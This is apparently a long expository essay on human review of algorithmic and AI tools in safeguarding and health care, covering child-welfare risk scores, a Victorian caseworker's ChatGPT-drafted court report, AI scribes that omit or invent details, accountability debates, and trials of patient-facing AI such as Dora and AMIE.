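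The Colorado trial seems to point the other way, since Grimon and Mills found that seeing a score reduced racial disparities in workers' decisions about low-risk children. They suggest that the score led workers to start comparing low-scoring Black children with other low-scoring children. De-Arteaga and colleagues found little change after the Allegheny launch, with screeners investigating slightly fewer Black children and slightly more white children.

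These results can all be true because each study made a different comparison. Suppose Black children are investigated more often than white children, and the gap is 12 percentage points when workers decide without a tool and 10 when they see the tool's scores, but would be 18 if the tool decided alone. Researchers who compare the tool alone with workers who see its scores will conclude that human review cut the gap by 8 points, while those who compare workers with and without the scores will conclude that the tool cut it by 2.

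A service can learn whether introducing the tool makes its decisions fairer only by comparing workers who use the tool with unaided workers. Comparing workers who use the tool with the tool alone shows what the service would lose by removing the reviewers. However, the Allegheny tool never decided anything by itself, so that result depends on the researchers' assumption about how to turn its scores into decisions.

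### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules requiring human review can do harm. He claims that people cannot reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes, so a rule that relies on them leaves the mistakes in place while giving officials "a false sense of security". An agency can then adopt a flawed tool, point to the reviewer whenever anyone objects, and avoid responsibility for the results.

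An NHS trust's committee could easily approve an inaccurate tool because staff will check its output. Suppose two out of three alerts from a risk score will be wrong. A member objects, the supplier replies that a nurse will check every alert, and the committee approves the purchase. It no longer sees its main reason to refuse, although nobody has tested whether nurses can tell the right alerts from the wrong ones.

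People sometimes do correct algorithms, as the Allegheny screeners did. That weakens Green's starting claim, but much of his argument still holds. The screeners had good records, time and experience, and a policy that only requires "human oversight" doesn't guarantee any of these.

Another reply is that removing the reviewer would make matters worse. Grimon and Mills calculated that children would have done no better under the model alone than under workers who saw its scores, which supports this reply. Green can answer that the agency could instead not use the tool at all. His argument is strongest when human review is used to justify buying a tool that would otherwise fail its assessment. It is not a reason for a service that already has a tool to stop checking its output.

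### The Victorian court report

Around September 2023, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court. The court relies on such reports to decide whether a child needs protection and what order to make. The child's parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child, and the court had already removed the child from their care under interim orders. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), examined the case in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

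The court report described how the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later treated the same doll as a strength of the family because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". The report also referred to sexual and violent behaviour as "alleged misconduct" and credited the adults with caring parenting. The department that runs child protection told OVIC that the wording minimised the risk to the child.

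Two people had the chance to correct the errors before the court received the report. The worker said they checked what ChatGPT wrote and changed it where necessary. The team manager then reviewed and signed off the report. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, one of the department's lawyers read it and noticed the odd language and the poor risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. The errors didn't change what the department or the court decided.

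The manager did not need the case file to find the worst mistake, because both descriptions of the doll were in the same document. Clumsy writing, including American spelling and sentences that made no sense, gave the lawyer clues. A more capable model would be less likely to make such a crude mistake, but its smoother writing would also give readers less reason to be suspicious.

ChatGPT had supplied part of the assessment of how well the parents could care for the child, which the court had to weigh. Formally, AI made no decision, since a worker wrote the report, a manager approved it and the court had the final say. A rule that forbids AI to make safeguarding decisions could fail to cover this use, because everybody involved would have described it as help with writing.

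The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100, across court reports, case notes, case plans and risk assessments. None had the same potential as the first case to distort the assessment of risk. The figure of 100 is rough because the signs included unusually sophisticated language and overly positive descriptions, and reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether they were seeing ChatGPT or ordinary poor practice. Colleagues had known about the worker's use of ChatGPT for three or four months, and possibly longer.

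Nearly 900 of the department's roughly 7,000 employees opened the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023. The department couldn't tell from its logs what they had typed. In April 2024 it emailed them to ask how they used such tools, and ten replied.

OVIC concluded that the department had seriously breached two of the state's privacy principles by failing to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and to protect it from disclosure. The worker denied giving ChatGPT any personal information, but OVIC found on the balance of probabilities that they had, including names. The department had no rules specific to generative AI when the worker wrote the report. It issued guidance in October 2023, but OVIC considered the risks in child protection "too great to be managed by policy and guidance alone".

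OVIC therefore ordered the department to:

- tell child protection staff not to use web-based generative AI text tools for their work;
- block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grammarly;
- scan regularly for similar new tools, so that it could block those too;
- prevent child protection staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

The department had to put the blocks in place by 5 November 2024 and keep them until 5 November 2026. It could apply to have them lifted earlier if it could show it had better controls, and OVIC accepted that advances in language models might change the risks. The department accepted the breaches but called the case an isolated incident. It also said OVIC had not found any staff using generative AI to write sensitive material. OVIC rejected this, saying it had found the opposite.

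The department had to send OVIC four progress reports on how well the measures worked, with the last due on 3 September 2026. In August 2026, OVIC's public page on the case still had its September 2024 text and showed no progress reports or changes to the order. Unless OVIC acts again, the duty to block the tools ends in November 2026.

The blocks address the leak of personal information more directly than the failure of review. A manager who signs off a contradictory report written with ChatGPT might also sign off one that a tired colleague wrote without it.

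### Scribes in social work and health records

Transcription tools use AI to draft routine records. *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*, from the profession's regulator, Social Work England, lists transcription software and support for case recording among the AI tools social workers use most. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland in 2025. CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social care law, describes the research and what it means for practice.

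The British Association of Social Workers' *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that one social worker told the institute a tool had "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" when the client had "at no point" talked about it. The social worker caught the error by checking, but if it had stayed in the record, it could have carried over into every later assessment of the client. A tool that removed a real mention of suicide would be even more dangerous.

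CASCAIDr reports that some social workers spent up to an hour checking the text, while others skimmed it for a few minutes. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the finding that social workers take full responsibility for what the AI tools produce, but disagree about how reliable the tools are and what a "human in the loop" means. Two councils with the same review rules could therefore offer very different protection.

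The interviews can't show how often the tools make mistakes or how often staff catch them, because social workers can describe only the errors they noticed. Writing for the institute in *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026) says that the tools could give social workers much more time with people, but that it is unclear how well review works. Local Government Lawyer reports in *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* that the institute found councils' evaluation of the tools "limited and light-touch".

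Even a careful reader cannot detect some faults from a single record. Researchers at the London School of Economics found that Gemma, a Google language model, played down women's physical and mental health problems compared with men's when it summarised case notes. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) gives "disabled", "unable" and "complex" as examples of the terms involved. A social worker checking one woman's summary might find every sentence accurate, because the bias appears only when someone compares many summaries of women with many of men. That comparison is a job for the council or the supplier.

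Scribes can also make a record more complete. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave a scribe to four social workers who looked after older people at home in South Korea. Over two weeks, the workers found that it brought up information they had missed during interviews. The study is too small to give much idea of how often this happens. The nurse, busy with the blood pressure cuff, could well miss something that a microphone picks up.

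NHS England published guidance on ambient scribes in spring 2026. According to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026), clinicians must check and correct the output before it enters the patient's record, and they remain fully responsible for its accuracy. The guidance recommends extra checks in complex situations, such as translation. Clinicians must also tell patients at the start that the tool is on, and may not use it if the patient objects.

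Once a clinician has verified the summary, the service should normally delete the recording and the transcript. This protects patients' privacy, since a recording of someone describing abuse could endanger them if the wrong person obtained it. It also means that usually nobody can check the summary against the original conversation after the clinician has. Under the guidance, services may keep recordings if they have a clear justification, such as monitoring the tool's performance.

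### A summary with one sentence missing

Suppose the nurse uses a scribe at the bruising appointment. She tells the man and his aunt that it is on, and neither objects. As he rolls his sleeve down, he says, "It's when I'm slow getting out of the bath." The nurse is typing in the blood pressure reading and barely hears him. The scribe transcribes the remark but leaves it out of the summary, perhaps because it doesn't seem to belong to a blood pressure check. The summary reads:

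> Routine blood pressure check. Bruising noted on upper arm, of varying age. Aunt reports that patient often bumps into things. Blood pressure normal. Review in six months.

Every sentence in the summary is true. The nurse checks it at the end of the clinic, finds nothing wrong and approves it, and the system deletes the recording. She is still uneasy about the bruises, so she asks the trust's safeguarding lead to look at the record. The lead reads the summary carefully but can't find the mistake, because nothing in the text suggests that the man said anything.

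False additions are easier to catch than omissions. If the summary had claimed that the man was suicidal, the lead could have asked the nurse whether he said so. A reviewer wouldn't know to ask about a remark that the summary left out.

A better scribe doesn't solve this problem for a lead who sees only the summary. Suppose that patients say something revealing in 200 of 1,000 similar appointments, and that the scribe leaves out 10 per cent of those remarks. Then 820 summaries contain no revealing remark, though the patient made one in 20 of those appointments. A lead who reads one of the 820 would be right to put the chance of a missing remark at only about 2 per cent. If the scribe left out half the remarks, the chance would be 11 per cent. The better scribe leaves out far fewer remarks, but the lead has less reason to ask about the ones it does leave out.

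Adding more reviewers helps little if they all read the same summary. Two people who each independently catch 70 per cent of errors will together miss only 9 per cent. But a social worker at the council who receives the nurse's summary will miss the remark about the bath, as the safeguarding lead would, because the summary leaves it out. To find it, somebody has to ask the nurse what she remembers or, better, talk to the man without his aunt present.

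### What reviewers need

Reviewers need access to the source, because without it they can judge only whether the output looks plausible. The source is the family's records and the new allegation for a risk score, and the recording or transcript for a scribe's summary. The clinician should check the summary while she still remembers the conversation. Before opening it, the nurse could also write down anything that worried her. If she had noted that the man glanced at his aunt before the aunt answered for him, she would see that the summary left this out. Her notes wouldn't help her catch the omission of a remark she never heard, but writing them takes less than a minute.

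Suppliers market AI scribes as a way to save time, but checking the drafts takes up some of the time saved. If a tool saves a social worker 15 minutes of writing on each of eight visits, it saves two hours. A proper check of ten minutes per visit takes 80 minutes of that, leaving 40. If a manager fills the whole two hours with extra visits, staff won't have time to check the drafts properly.

Staff also need the authority to disagree, and how easily they can do so affects which mistakes they correct. An Allegheny screener could investigate a family with a low score without asking anyone, but needed a supervisor's approval to close a case with the mandatory label. This may partly explain why screeners corrected low scores better than high ones, although the study can't show the cause. The equivalent in an NHS service is a nurse who can raise a safeguarding concern whatever the software's output,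 without first having to justify disagreeing with it.

A service can test whether review works by comparing how often staff override the tool when it is wrong with how often they override it when it is right. The overall override rate means little, because if nurses accept every output, the tool may be excellent or the nurses may not be reading what it produces. In Allegheny, screeners closed 34 per cent of all cases that carried the mandatory label and 43 per cent of those that carried it by mistake.

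Few services will have a technical fault to learn from, and they shouldn't create one in live cases. They can put deliberate errors into training records, or have a second person compare a random sample of recordings with the approved summaries. Suppose the second person checks 100 appointments and finds that the scribe's drafts left out a safeguarding fact in ten, and that clinicians put it back in four of those. The clinicians caught 40 per cent of the errors, but with only ten errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. To narrow that range, a single clinic would need to sample far more appointments or combine its results with those of other clinics using the same tool.

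## Whether a person must answer for a safeguarding decision

Suppose a system wrongly handled 60 of every 1,000 safeguarding concerns, and staff wrongly handled 100. A service that cared only about the number of errors would let the system decide. The main argument for keeping a person in charge even then is about accountability:

1. Safeguarding decisions override people's privacy, family life or wishes.
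2. The people affected have a claim to reasons and to a chance to contest them.
3. Only someone whom others can question and sanction can meet that claim.
4. So a person must decide.

The conclusion goes further than the premises, which show at most that a person must answer for the decision. A director of social services could answer for thousands of decisions that software made. Ruling that out requires a further claim, that nobody can properly answer for a decision they did not make or control.

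### What the decisions override

The first premise is true of only some steps in safeguarding. The nurse can ask the man with the bruises how he got them without overriding anything, but if she tells the council after he has refused consent, she overrides his privacy and his wishes, and the council may then disrupt the only home he has.

It also leaves out decisions to do nothing. A council that closes the man's case overrides nobody, but may leave him with someone who hurts him. He has at least as strong a claim to an explanation as his aunt would have if the council investigated her, but he is much less likely to ask for one because he may not know there was a case. If accountability covered only interventions, software could make the decisions that people are least likely to challenge.

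### Reasons and appeals

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American legal scholar Huq (2020) considers several grounds for such a right and finds that none supports it in general. One of his arguments is that human review can add errors. He starts from the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. An official investigated and found the error. But people whom the system correctly refused can appeal too, and wealth or education may be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of the case.

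Suppose software starts enquiries into 100 families, ten of them by mistake. Six of those ten families appeal, and so do 24 of the other 90. The reviewer rightly stops five enquiries and wrongly stops six. The appeals raise the council's errors from ten to 11, and six of those 11 leave people at risk. In safeguarding, the person best able to appeal may be the abuser. Of the aunt and nephew in the bruising case, only the aunt answers questions fluently.

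Huq also points out that differences between American judges' sentences grew, almost doubling in some places, after the US Supreme Court stopped treating the federal sentencing guidelines as binding in 2005. But the call screeners in Allegheny County often made sound decisions despite wrong scores. Whether review adds errors seems to depend heavily on what the reviewer can see.

Even a lower overall error rate would not settle the matter, because it does not answer the complaint of a woman the council wrongly suspects of assault. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) would require the decision-maker to rule out that a person is an exception before applying the rule, and to take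 more care where the possible harm is greater. In the bruising case, the decision-maker would have to look for evidence such as a letter about a medicine that causes bruising before relying on a score.

Huq concedes that someone might fairly object to an algorithm settling a question of cause or of values, because the method would be wrong for the question however accurate it was. Safeguarding often raises both kinds of question. Whether someone gripped the man's arm is a question of cause, and how much risk he may run to stay with his aunt is a question of values. Huq was writing about tools that find correlations, and he thought research might remove the limit on causal questions within a decade. Language models can already discuss the possible causes of a bruise, but better technology does less to answer the objection about values.

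Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. A risk score is well calibrated if about 20 per cent of the people it rates at 20 per cent turn out to be at risk. That protects people as a group but gives the aunt no argument to make about her own case. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the right has failed, but wants the law to involve people "before, after, and above the loop" instead of relying only on a person within it. In a council, that might mean involving service users in choosing a system, hearing appeals against its decisions and giving someone the power to switch it off.

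### Whether human reasons explain the decision

A person's stated reasons may not be the real ones. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them mentioned position as a reason. Similarly, the nurse might report the aunt because she disliked her, and then sincerely write that she did so because the bruises were of different ages.

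People have little advantage over a language model in accurately reporting how they reached a decision, but giving a reason also commits them to it. If the nurse relies on the age of the bruises, the aunt can produce the letter about the medicine, and the nurse must then withdraw the reason or defend it. She must also treat the next patient with similar bruises the same way or explain the difference. A model can write the same reason, but it commits nobody until a person or an organisation adopts it.

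Signing a draft decision may not be enough to make it the signer's own. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for software to draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents, with the aim of cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee who agrees with the draft signs it, but one who disagrees has to revise it, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy, so agreeing is much less trouble. If a claimant later asks the referee to explain the ruling, the referee may do little more than repeat the draft. If a council used such a tool for safeguarding, someone would sign every decision, but perhaps nobody could defend any of them.

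### Responsibility gaps

Philosophers have argued since the early 2000s about who is responsible when a machine that learns does harm. Andreas Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. The makers and operators of a learning machine often cannot, so there may be nobody to answer for some of its actions. Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), applied the idea to autonomous weapons. If such a weapon commits a war crime, he argued, the programmer did not foresee it and the commander did not control it, while punishing the machine would be meaningless. He concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

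A model that closed the man's case would seem to leave the same gap, because its developer had never heard of him and no social worker saw the file. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied to Sparrow in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that the crucial question is whether the technology distributes risk fairly, and that the public has a responsibility to regulate how manufacturers design it. On similar reasoning, the council is responsible because it chose the model, set the cut-off and accepted that some cases would go wrong.

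An organisation can answer for a decision in ways that an individual cannot. It can pay compensation and correct the system for everyone, and inspectors and courts can question it. But no regulator can strike a council off a professional register, and the public pays its fines. Large organisations can also divide responsibility among so many people that none of them has to explain the decision.

The third premise is therefore false if "someone" means an individual. However, an organisation can speak only through its staff. When the man's advocate asks why the council closed his case, the council can give more than its general policy only if an officer has looked at his file. An officer could do that after the decision, provided the records are good enough. Looking only afterwards may be acceptable for a decision to offer training in lifting, which the council can easily undo, but it is much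 less acceptable for a decision that leaves him in danger for a month.

*Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (2023) makes a more basic objection to machines as decision-makers. It argues that moral duties hold between beings who share authority and could in principle exchange roles, which a machine cannot do with a human. But a council cannot exchange roles with a frightened man either, and nearly everyone thinks it owes him something. The argument may well show that software has no duties of its own, but this does not mean that a council may never use software to carry out the council's duties.

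John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that a responsibility gap can be welcome. Some choices wrong somebody whatever one does, and leaving them to a machine could spare people a heavy burden. Separating the man from his only relative might be such a choice. But if a machine made it, the man and his aunt would have no person to argue with, and the social worker would lose the unease that may make her check the file again.

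### The moral crumple zone

A service can formally fill the gap by making a member of staff responsible for each output. But Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. The term "moral crumple zone" compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

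One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a key part of the plant, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but points out that managers had ignored recurring problems with the filters and that the designers had left the operators without the information they needed.

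The nurse would be in much the same position if she approved an AI summary that left out the man's remark about the bath. Her name would be on the record, but not that of the manager who filled her clinic. A fair investigator would ask whether another careful nurse, with the same screen and the same few minutes, would have caught the omission. If not, punishing her will not make the next summary safer. But she is partly to blame if she ignored an obvious contradiction.

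People cannot fairly answer for decisions they had no real power to change. That is a reason to give the reviewer more control, but equally a reason to hold the organisation responsible instead.

### Who carries the liability for AI advice

*Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports that all 21 NHS doctors in the Shared CAIRE project said the clinician would be liable if a patient came to harm. The doctors held mock consultations about diabetes or childbirth with actors as patients. Most of the consultations included what looked like an AI tool, but the researchers had written its output beforehand and had made some of its recommendations conflict with clinical guidance.

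Other clinicians then read transcripts and said who would be responsible. They named the clinician in only 30 of their 67 answers (45 per cent). Another 18 answers did not fit the listed options, and in four of those they named the hospital trust. The two groups answered slightly different questions, since a person can be responsible without being legally liable. Even so, the doctors who had used the tool were far surer that they would be liable than the other clinicians were that the clinician would be responsible.

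In one version, the tool talked to the patient alone and agreed on a treatment, and the doctor then either signed it off or arranged an appointment. Every doctor given this version chose to see the patient. One doctor thought that clinicians would escape liability only if the AI read the notes, made the decision and dealt with the patient entirely without them. That arrangement would again create a responsibility gap.

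Lawton and colleagues think the doctors are right about the law. The UK's product liability rules come from a 1985 European directive and fit AI badly, so a clinician or patient has little chance of holding the designer to account. The EU has since reformed the directive, but the reforms do not apply in the UK. A clinician may therefore become a "liability sink", bearing liability that others should share. The project's funder, the MPS Foundation, has an interest in this conclusion because it is linked to the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims.

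Until the law changes, Lawton and colleagues want AI tools to give clinicians information but not recommendations. The nurse would see a note that the man had unexplained bruises at two earlier visits, but no advice to report his aunt. She would not have to justify departing from a recommendation, but she could still be held responsible if the tool had missed a third visit.

### What professional bodies expect

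Existing professional standards put the duty to explain decisions on individuals. The General Medical Council (GMC) expects the doctors it regulates to be able to explain and justify their decisions, and the British Association of Social Workers' code of ethics expects the same of social workers. Social Work England's standards also require social workers to clarify who is accountable for work they delegate, and none of these duties depends on which tool the professional used.

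Guidance specific to AI is scarcer. Smith, Ives and colleagues (2026), in *How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals*, name an undated GMC resource as one of few examples. They report on a February 2026 workshop held by the Professional Standards Authority (PSA), which oversees the regulators of health professionals and of social workers in England. The 38 attendees were mostly service users and regulators, and the report gives their views, not PSA policy. Professionals who use AI had separate events.

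One case at the workshop resembled the false record of suicidal thoughts that a social worker described to the Ada Lovelace Institute. This time a social worker with a heavy caseload skimmed the transcript for a couple of minutes and missed the error, which led to a distressing and unnecessary mental health assessment. The group that discussed this case held the social worker responsible for the accuracy of the record, just as someone who dictates a letter must check the typing. But they did not think responsibility should automatically lead to punishment, and they wanted employers to allow enough time for checking.

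Smith and colleagues warn of a "perfect storm" that turns professionals into moral crumple zones. It arises when an employer encourages or requires the use of AI, staff have too little power to challenge it, and they keep all the responsibility. The report suggests that regulators could define what care a professional must take, such as:

- confirming that the tool has approval for the purpose;
- following the guidance on its use;
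- checking whether its output looks valid on its face;
- reporting errors.

This would give the nurse a defence if she had done all four, but it would not protect the man, because a summary that omits his remark about the bath looks valid. Smith and colleagues also accept that regulators probably cannot settle who is liable, which is a matter for legislation and the courts.

### Which decider a person at risk would choose

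Someone at risk of abuse might care more about being safe than about having a person to blame. If they did not know whether they would be the victim or the wrongly suspected relative, most people would have good reason to prefer a system that made 60 errors to staff who made 100.

But that depends on the kind of error. Suppose all 60 of the system's errors are missed abuse, while the staff's 100 errors are 30 missed cases and 70 needless enquiries. The system is more accurate overall but misses twice as many cases of abuse. The man should therefore prefer the staff, although an innocent aunt should prefer the system because it makes no needless enquiries.

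People sometimes reject a more accurate tool. Huq describes how, in 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using an effective model for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city returned to human judgement and found far fewer. Huq suspects that the wish for a human decision may be little more than habit, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* predicts that the public may in time ask for decisions by AI. Habit still has some weight in law, though. Shany (2023) identifies broad political support as one of the things that have justified new human rights in practice.

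Huq also doubts that a human decision always shows more respect. A person who goes before an official has to let a powerful stranger examine their failings, and the stranger may dislike them. A man ashamed of needing help in the bath might well prefer software. Solove and Matsumi (2023) reply to such arguments in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. They argue that human flaws do not by themselves make machines an improvement, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

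None of this is direct evidence about people at risk of abuse. In the Shared CAIRE project, the doctors did not mention the tool in 41 of 53 consultations, and most of the patients did not mind, but the patients were actors and a doctor was making the decision.

### Knowledge gained through a relationship

A separate argument is that safeguarding depends on things a worker learns only by getting to know someone. It combines a claim about information with a claim about authority, as the bruising case shows:

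| What matters | Information that software may lack | What someone must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| The man's wishes | What he says he wants when his aunt is out of the room | How much his wishes count against the danger |
| His mental capacity | How well he follows and weighs the choice, with help | Whether that is enough for him to decide for himself |
| Fear of his aunt | A glance, or a change in his manner when she leaves | Whether fear has made the choice for him |
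| What he left unsaid | A subject he keeps avoiding | Whether to press him now or wait |

AI lacks some of the information that staff have, but these gaps are not permanent. A camera could record a glance, and a system with ten years of notes might know more about a man than a nurse who met him this morning. Doctors in the Shared CAIRE project complained that the tool ignored a patient's traumatic earlier birth, or did not ask why a patient was anxious. The researchers had deliberately made some of its advice too simple, so these complaints show what doctors look for but aren't evidence that AI is unable to find it.

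Many human decision-makers, like the screening teams in Colorado, have never met the person either. But a carer who has helped the man wash for two years may know at once that something is wrong. The argument therefore supports asking the carer and seeing the man alone, but not a rule that lets any member of staff give the required approval. Closeness can also mislead, since a worker who has grown fond of the aunt may be slow to suspect her.

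Some of what matters emerges only when somebody talks to him. He may need several conversations to work out what he wants, and he may mention the bath only to someone who has promised to tell him before passing it on. If software displays that promise, the organisation has to keep it.

Even with complete information, someone would still have to make the judgements in the right-hand column. A neighbour may know the man far better than any social worker, but has no authority to decide whether he should go on living with his aunt. Parliament gave the council its safeguarding duties, and voters and courts can hold it to them. There is also no agreed right answer to score that decision against. A test of accuracy could show that a system was better than staff at telling whether someone had gripped his arm, but not that it was better at deciding how much danger he may accept to stay at home.

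## What trials and live services show about AI that talks to patients

A safeguarding decision needs someone with the authority to make it. An AI system that rings a patient about her eye drops may decide very little, so the case for or against it depends more on what happens during its calls. Trials and live services have so far reported few serious mistakes, but in nearly all of them a member of staff watched the conversation, approved the result or saw the patient soon afterwards. They are therefore fair evidence about supervised contact but very weak evidence about AI that talks to patients alone.

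### Follow-up calls after cataract surgery

Dora, a voice system from the Oxford company Ufonia, telephones patients after cataract surgery. It asks about redness, pain, worse vision, flashing lights and floaters (specks that drift across a person's view). *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* describes its use in the NHS, where Dora usually rings three to four weeks after the operation. It follows a rule-based script and gives a pass or fail recommendation, which a clinician reviews.

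Wanten, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, tested a Dutch version of Dora with 105 patients in Maastricht. Some of the researchers work for Ufonia. Every patient also had the clinic's usual care, which for most meant a clinician's phone call after one week and a hospital visit after four. So no patient relied on Dora to catch a complication, and the researchers could compare its assessments with clinicians' findings.

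These are the results after one week for the 87 patients who also had a clinician's call:

| | Clinician had a concern | Clinician had no concern |
|---|---|---|
| Dora flagged the patient | 1 | 50 |
| Dora cleared the patient | 0 | 36 |

Dora's sensitivity was 100 per cent, but that figure is based on a single patient, and the true value could plausibly be as low as 21 per cent. Only one of its 51 flags was right. None of the 36 patients it cleared was found to have a problem, which is a little more reassuring, although the true rate of problems among cleared patients could still be as high as about 8 per cent.

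Mishearing explains few of the false alarms. A clinician listened to recordings of 100 of the one-week calls without knowing Dora's results. The published percentages imply that this clinician, who had only the patients' scripted answers to go on, flagged 44 patients, compared with Dora's 56. Clinicians who phoned patients themselves had far fewer concerns, probably because they could ask any questions they wanted.

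Two patients told Dora they had floaters, but it failed to register their answers and asked again, as its rules required. Both then said no, and Dora recorded that they had none. They may have taken the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. Such a misunderstanding would do more harm on a call about something the patient was reluctant to mention.

Of 98 patients at four weeks, Dora cleared four whose hospital visit then led to an unexpected change in their care. Three had no symptoms, but an examination under a microscope showed inflammation, and one of them also had a fragment of the old lens in the eye. All three received steroid drops and extra appointments. The fourth had double vision caused by a problem in the eye that had not had the cataract operation. The clinician who listened to the recordings also missed all four, so these failures reflect the limits of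 telephone calls more than those of AI.

Whether Dora saves work depends on what the clinic did before. If Dora replaced a clinician's call to every patient, staff would only need to call about 59 in every 100. But some clinics don't check on patients a week after a routine operation. Dora would add about 59 calls for every 100 patients there, and on these figures staff would find nothing in all but one of those calls.

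An earlier British study, from 2024, reported a sensitivity of 94 per cent and a specificity of 86 per cent. Dora and the supervising clinician had both cleared ten patients who were then found to need a change of care at their hospital visit. *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care*, a review of the field, concludes that these results support further trials but do not justify replacing conventional visits everywhere.

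Dora is safe partly because it can say so little. The Dutch version had a finite set of sentences, so a bilingual clinician could check every translation in advance. The multilingual trial now in preparation will use a large language model for the conversation, while fixed rules will still produce the pass or fail. The new version could answer a Turkish speaker's unexpected question, but nobody can check all its possible answers beforehand, so the results for the scripted version do not carry over to it. NENC ICB and CSH Surrey also distinguish rule-based automation from AI in their policies, so their rules might cover the new version but not the scripted one.

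### Referral to talking therapy

Limbic Access, the self-referral assistant that chooses among anxiety questionnaires, runs on the websites of several NHS Talking Therapies services, which treat anxiety and depression in England. According to *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (2023), the chatbot checks whether a person is eligible, takes contact details and asks standard questions about depression, anxiety and daily life. It attaches the answers to the referral, so the clinician has them before the assessment. One provider piloted it with 7,176 patients before other services bought it. Some of the paper's authors developed the product and sell it.

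Most mistakes at this stage are easy to correct. If the chatbot picks the wrong questionnaire, the clinician can ask the right questions at the assessment. But if someone gives up halfway through, they may never reach a clinician.

A 2024 study of this tool by Habicht and colleagues is the best evidence that a chatbot can widen access. Referrals rose by 15 per cent at services that introduced the chatbot and by 6 per cent at similar services that did not. *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19* notes that the increase was particularly large among minority groups, such as bisexual and non-binary people. People from gender minorities valued being able to ask for help without a human judging them. The Habicht study was observational, though, and services that chose to buy a chatbot may have been making other improvements at the same time.

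A referral is also only the first step towards treatment. *Variations by ethnicity in referral and treatment pathways for IAPT service users*, which used records from four south London boroughs, found that people from ethnic minorities were less likely to refer themselves than White British people. Most minority groups were also less likely to get an assessment once referred, and less likely to get a treatment session once assessed. A chatbot on the website could reduce the first gap without changing the other two.

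A chatbot that increases referrals could also lengthen the queue. Suppose a service receives 1,000 referrals a month and has enough therapists for 900. If referrals rise by 15 per cent, its waiting list grows by 250 people a month instead of 100, unless the chatbot saves enough assessment time to make up the difference.

### Taking a history before an appointment

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. Earlier studies tested it on actors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 100 real patients who had urgent care appointments at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Google staff and hospital doctors ran the study, which had no comparison group of patients who didn't use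 AMIE.

A doctor closely supervised each chat, watching live through a shared screen, and could stop it if, for example, the patient seemed at risk of harm or became very distressed. The same doctor then spoke to the patient to correct any errors. Within five days the patient saw a clinician, who had received a transcript and a summary.

Doctors did not have to stop any of the 100 chats, though the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3 per cent. In three chats the doctor spoke to the patient. One patient had symptoms that could have meant an emergency, which the doctor ruled out. Another needed clearer advice on when to seek emergency care. In the third chat, AMIE had referred to the patient's past operation as a future one. Patients using the software alone would have had nobody to clarify the two points about emergencies.

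The final diagnosis was first on AMIE's list in 56 per cent of cases and among the first seven in 90 per cent. Doctors who did not know which plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses and the safety of its plans about as highly as the clinicians', but found its plans less practical and less cost-effective. These comparisons slightly overstate AMIE's performance, because the clinicians had been sent its list of possible diagnoses beforehand, so their agreement with it was not fully independent. In 52 of the 98 cases the researchers analysed, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so it was usually a clinician's opinion.

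In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed (27 per cent), the clinicians said they had not had a chance to look at the transcript or summary before the appointment. This was a research project at a leading teaching hospital, where staff knew that colleagues were studying them, so the same check would probably fail at least as often in an ordinary clinic.

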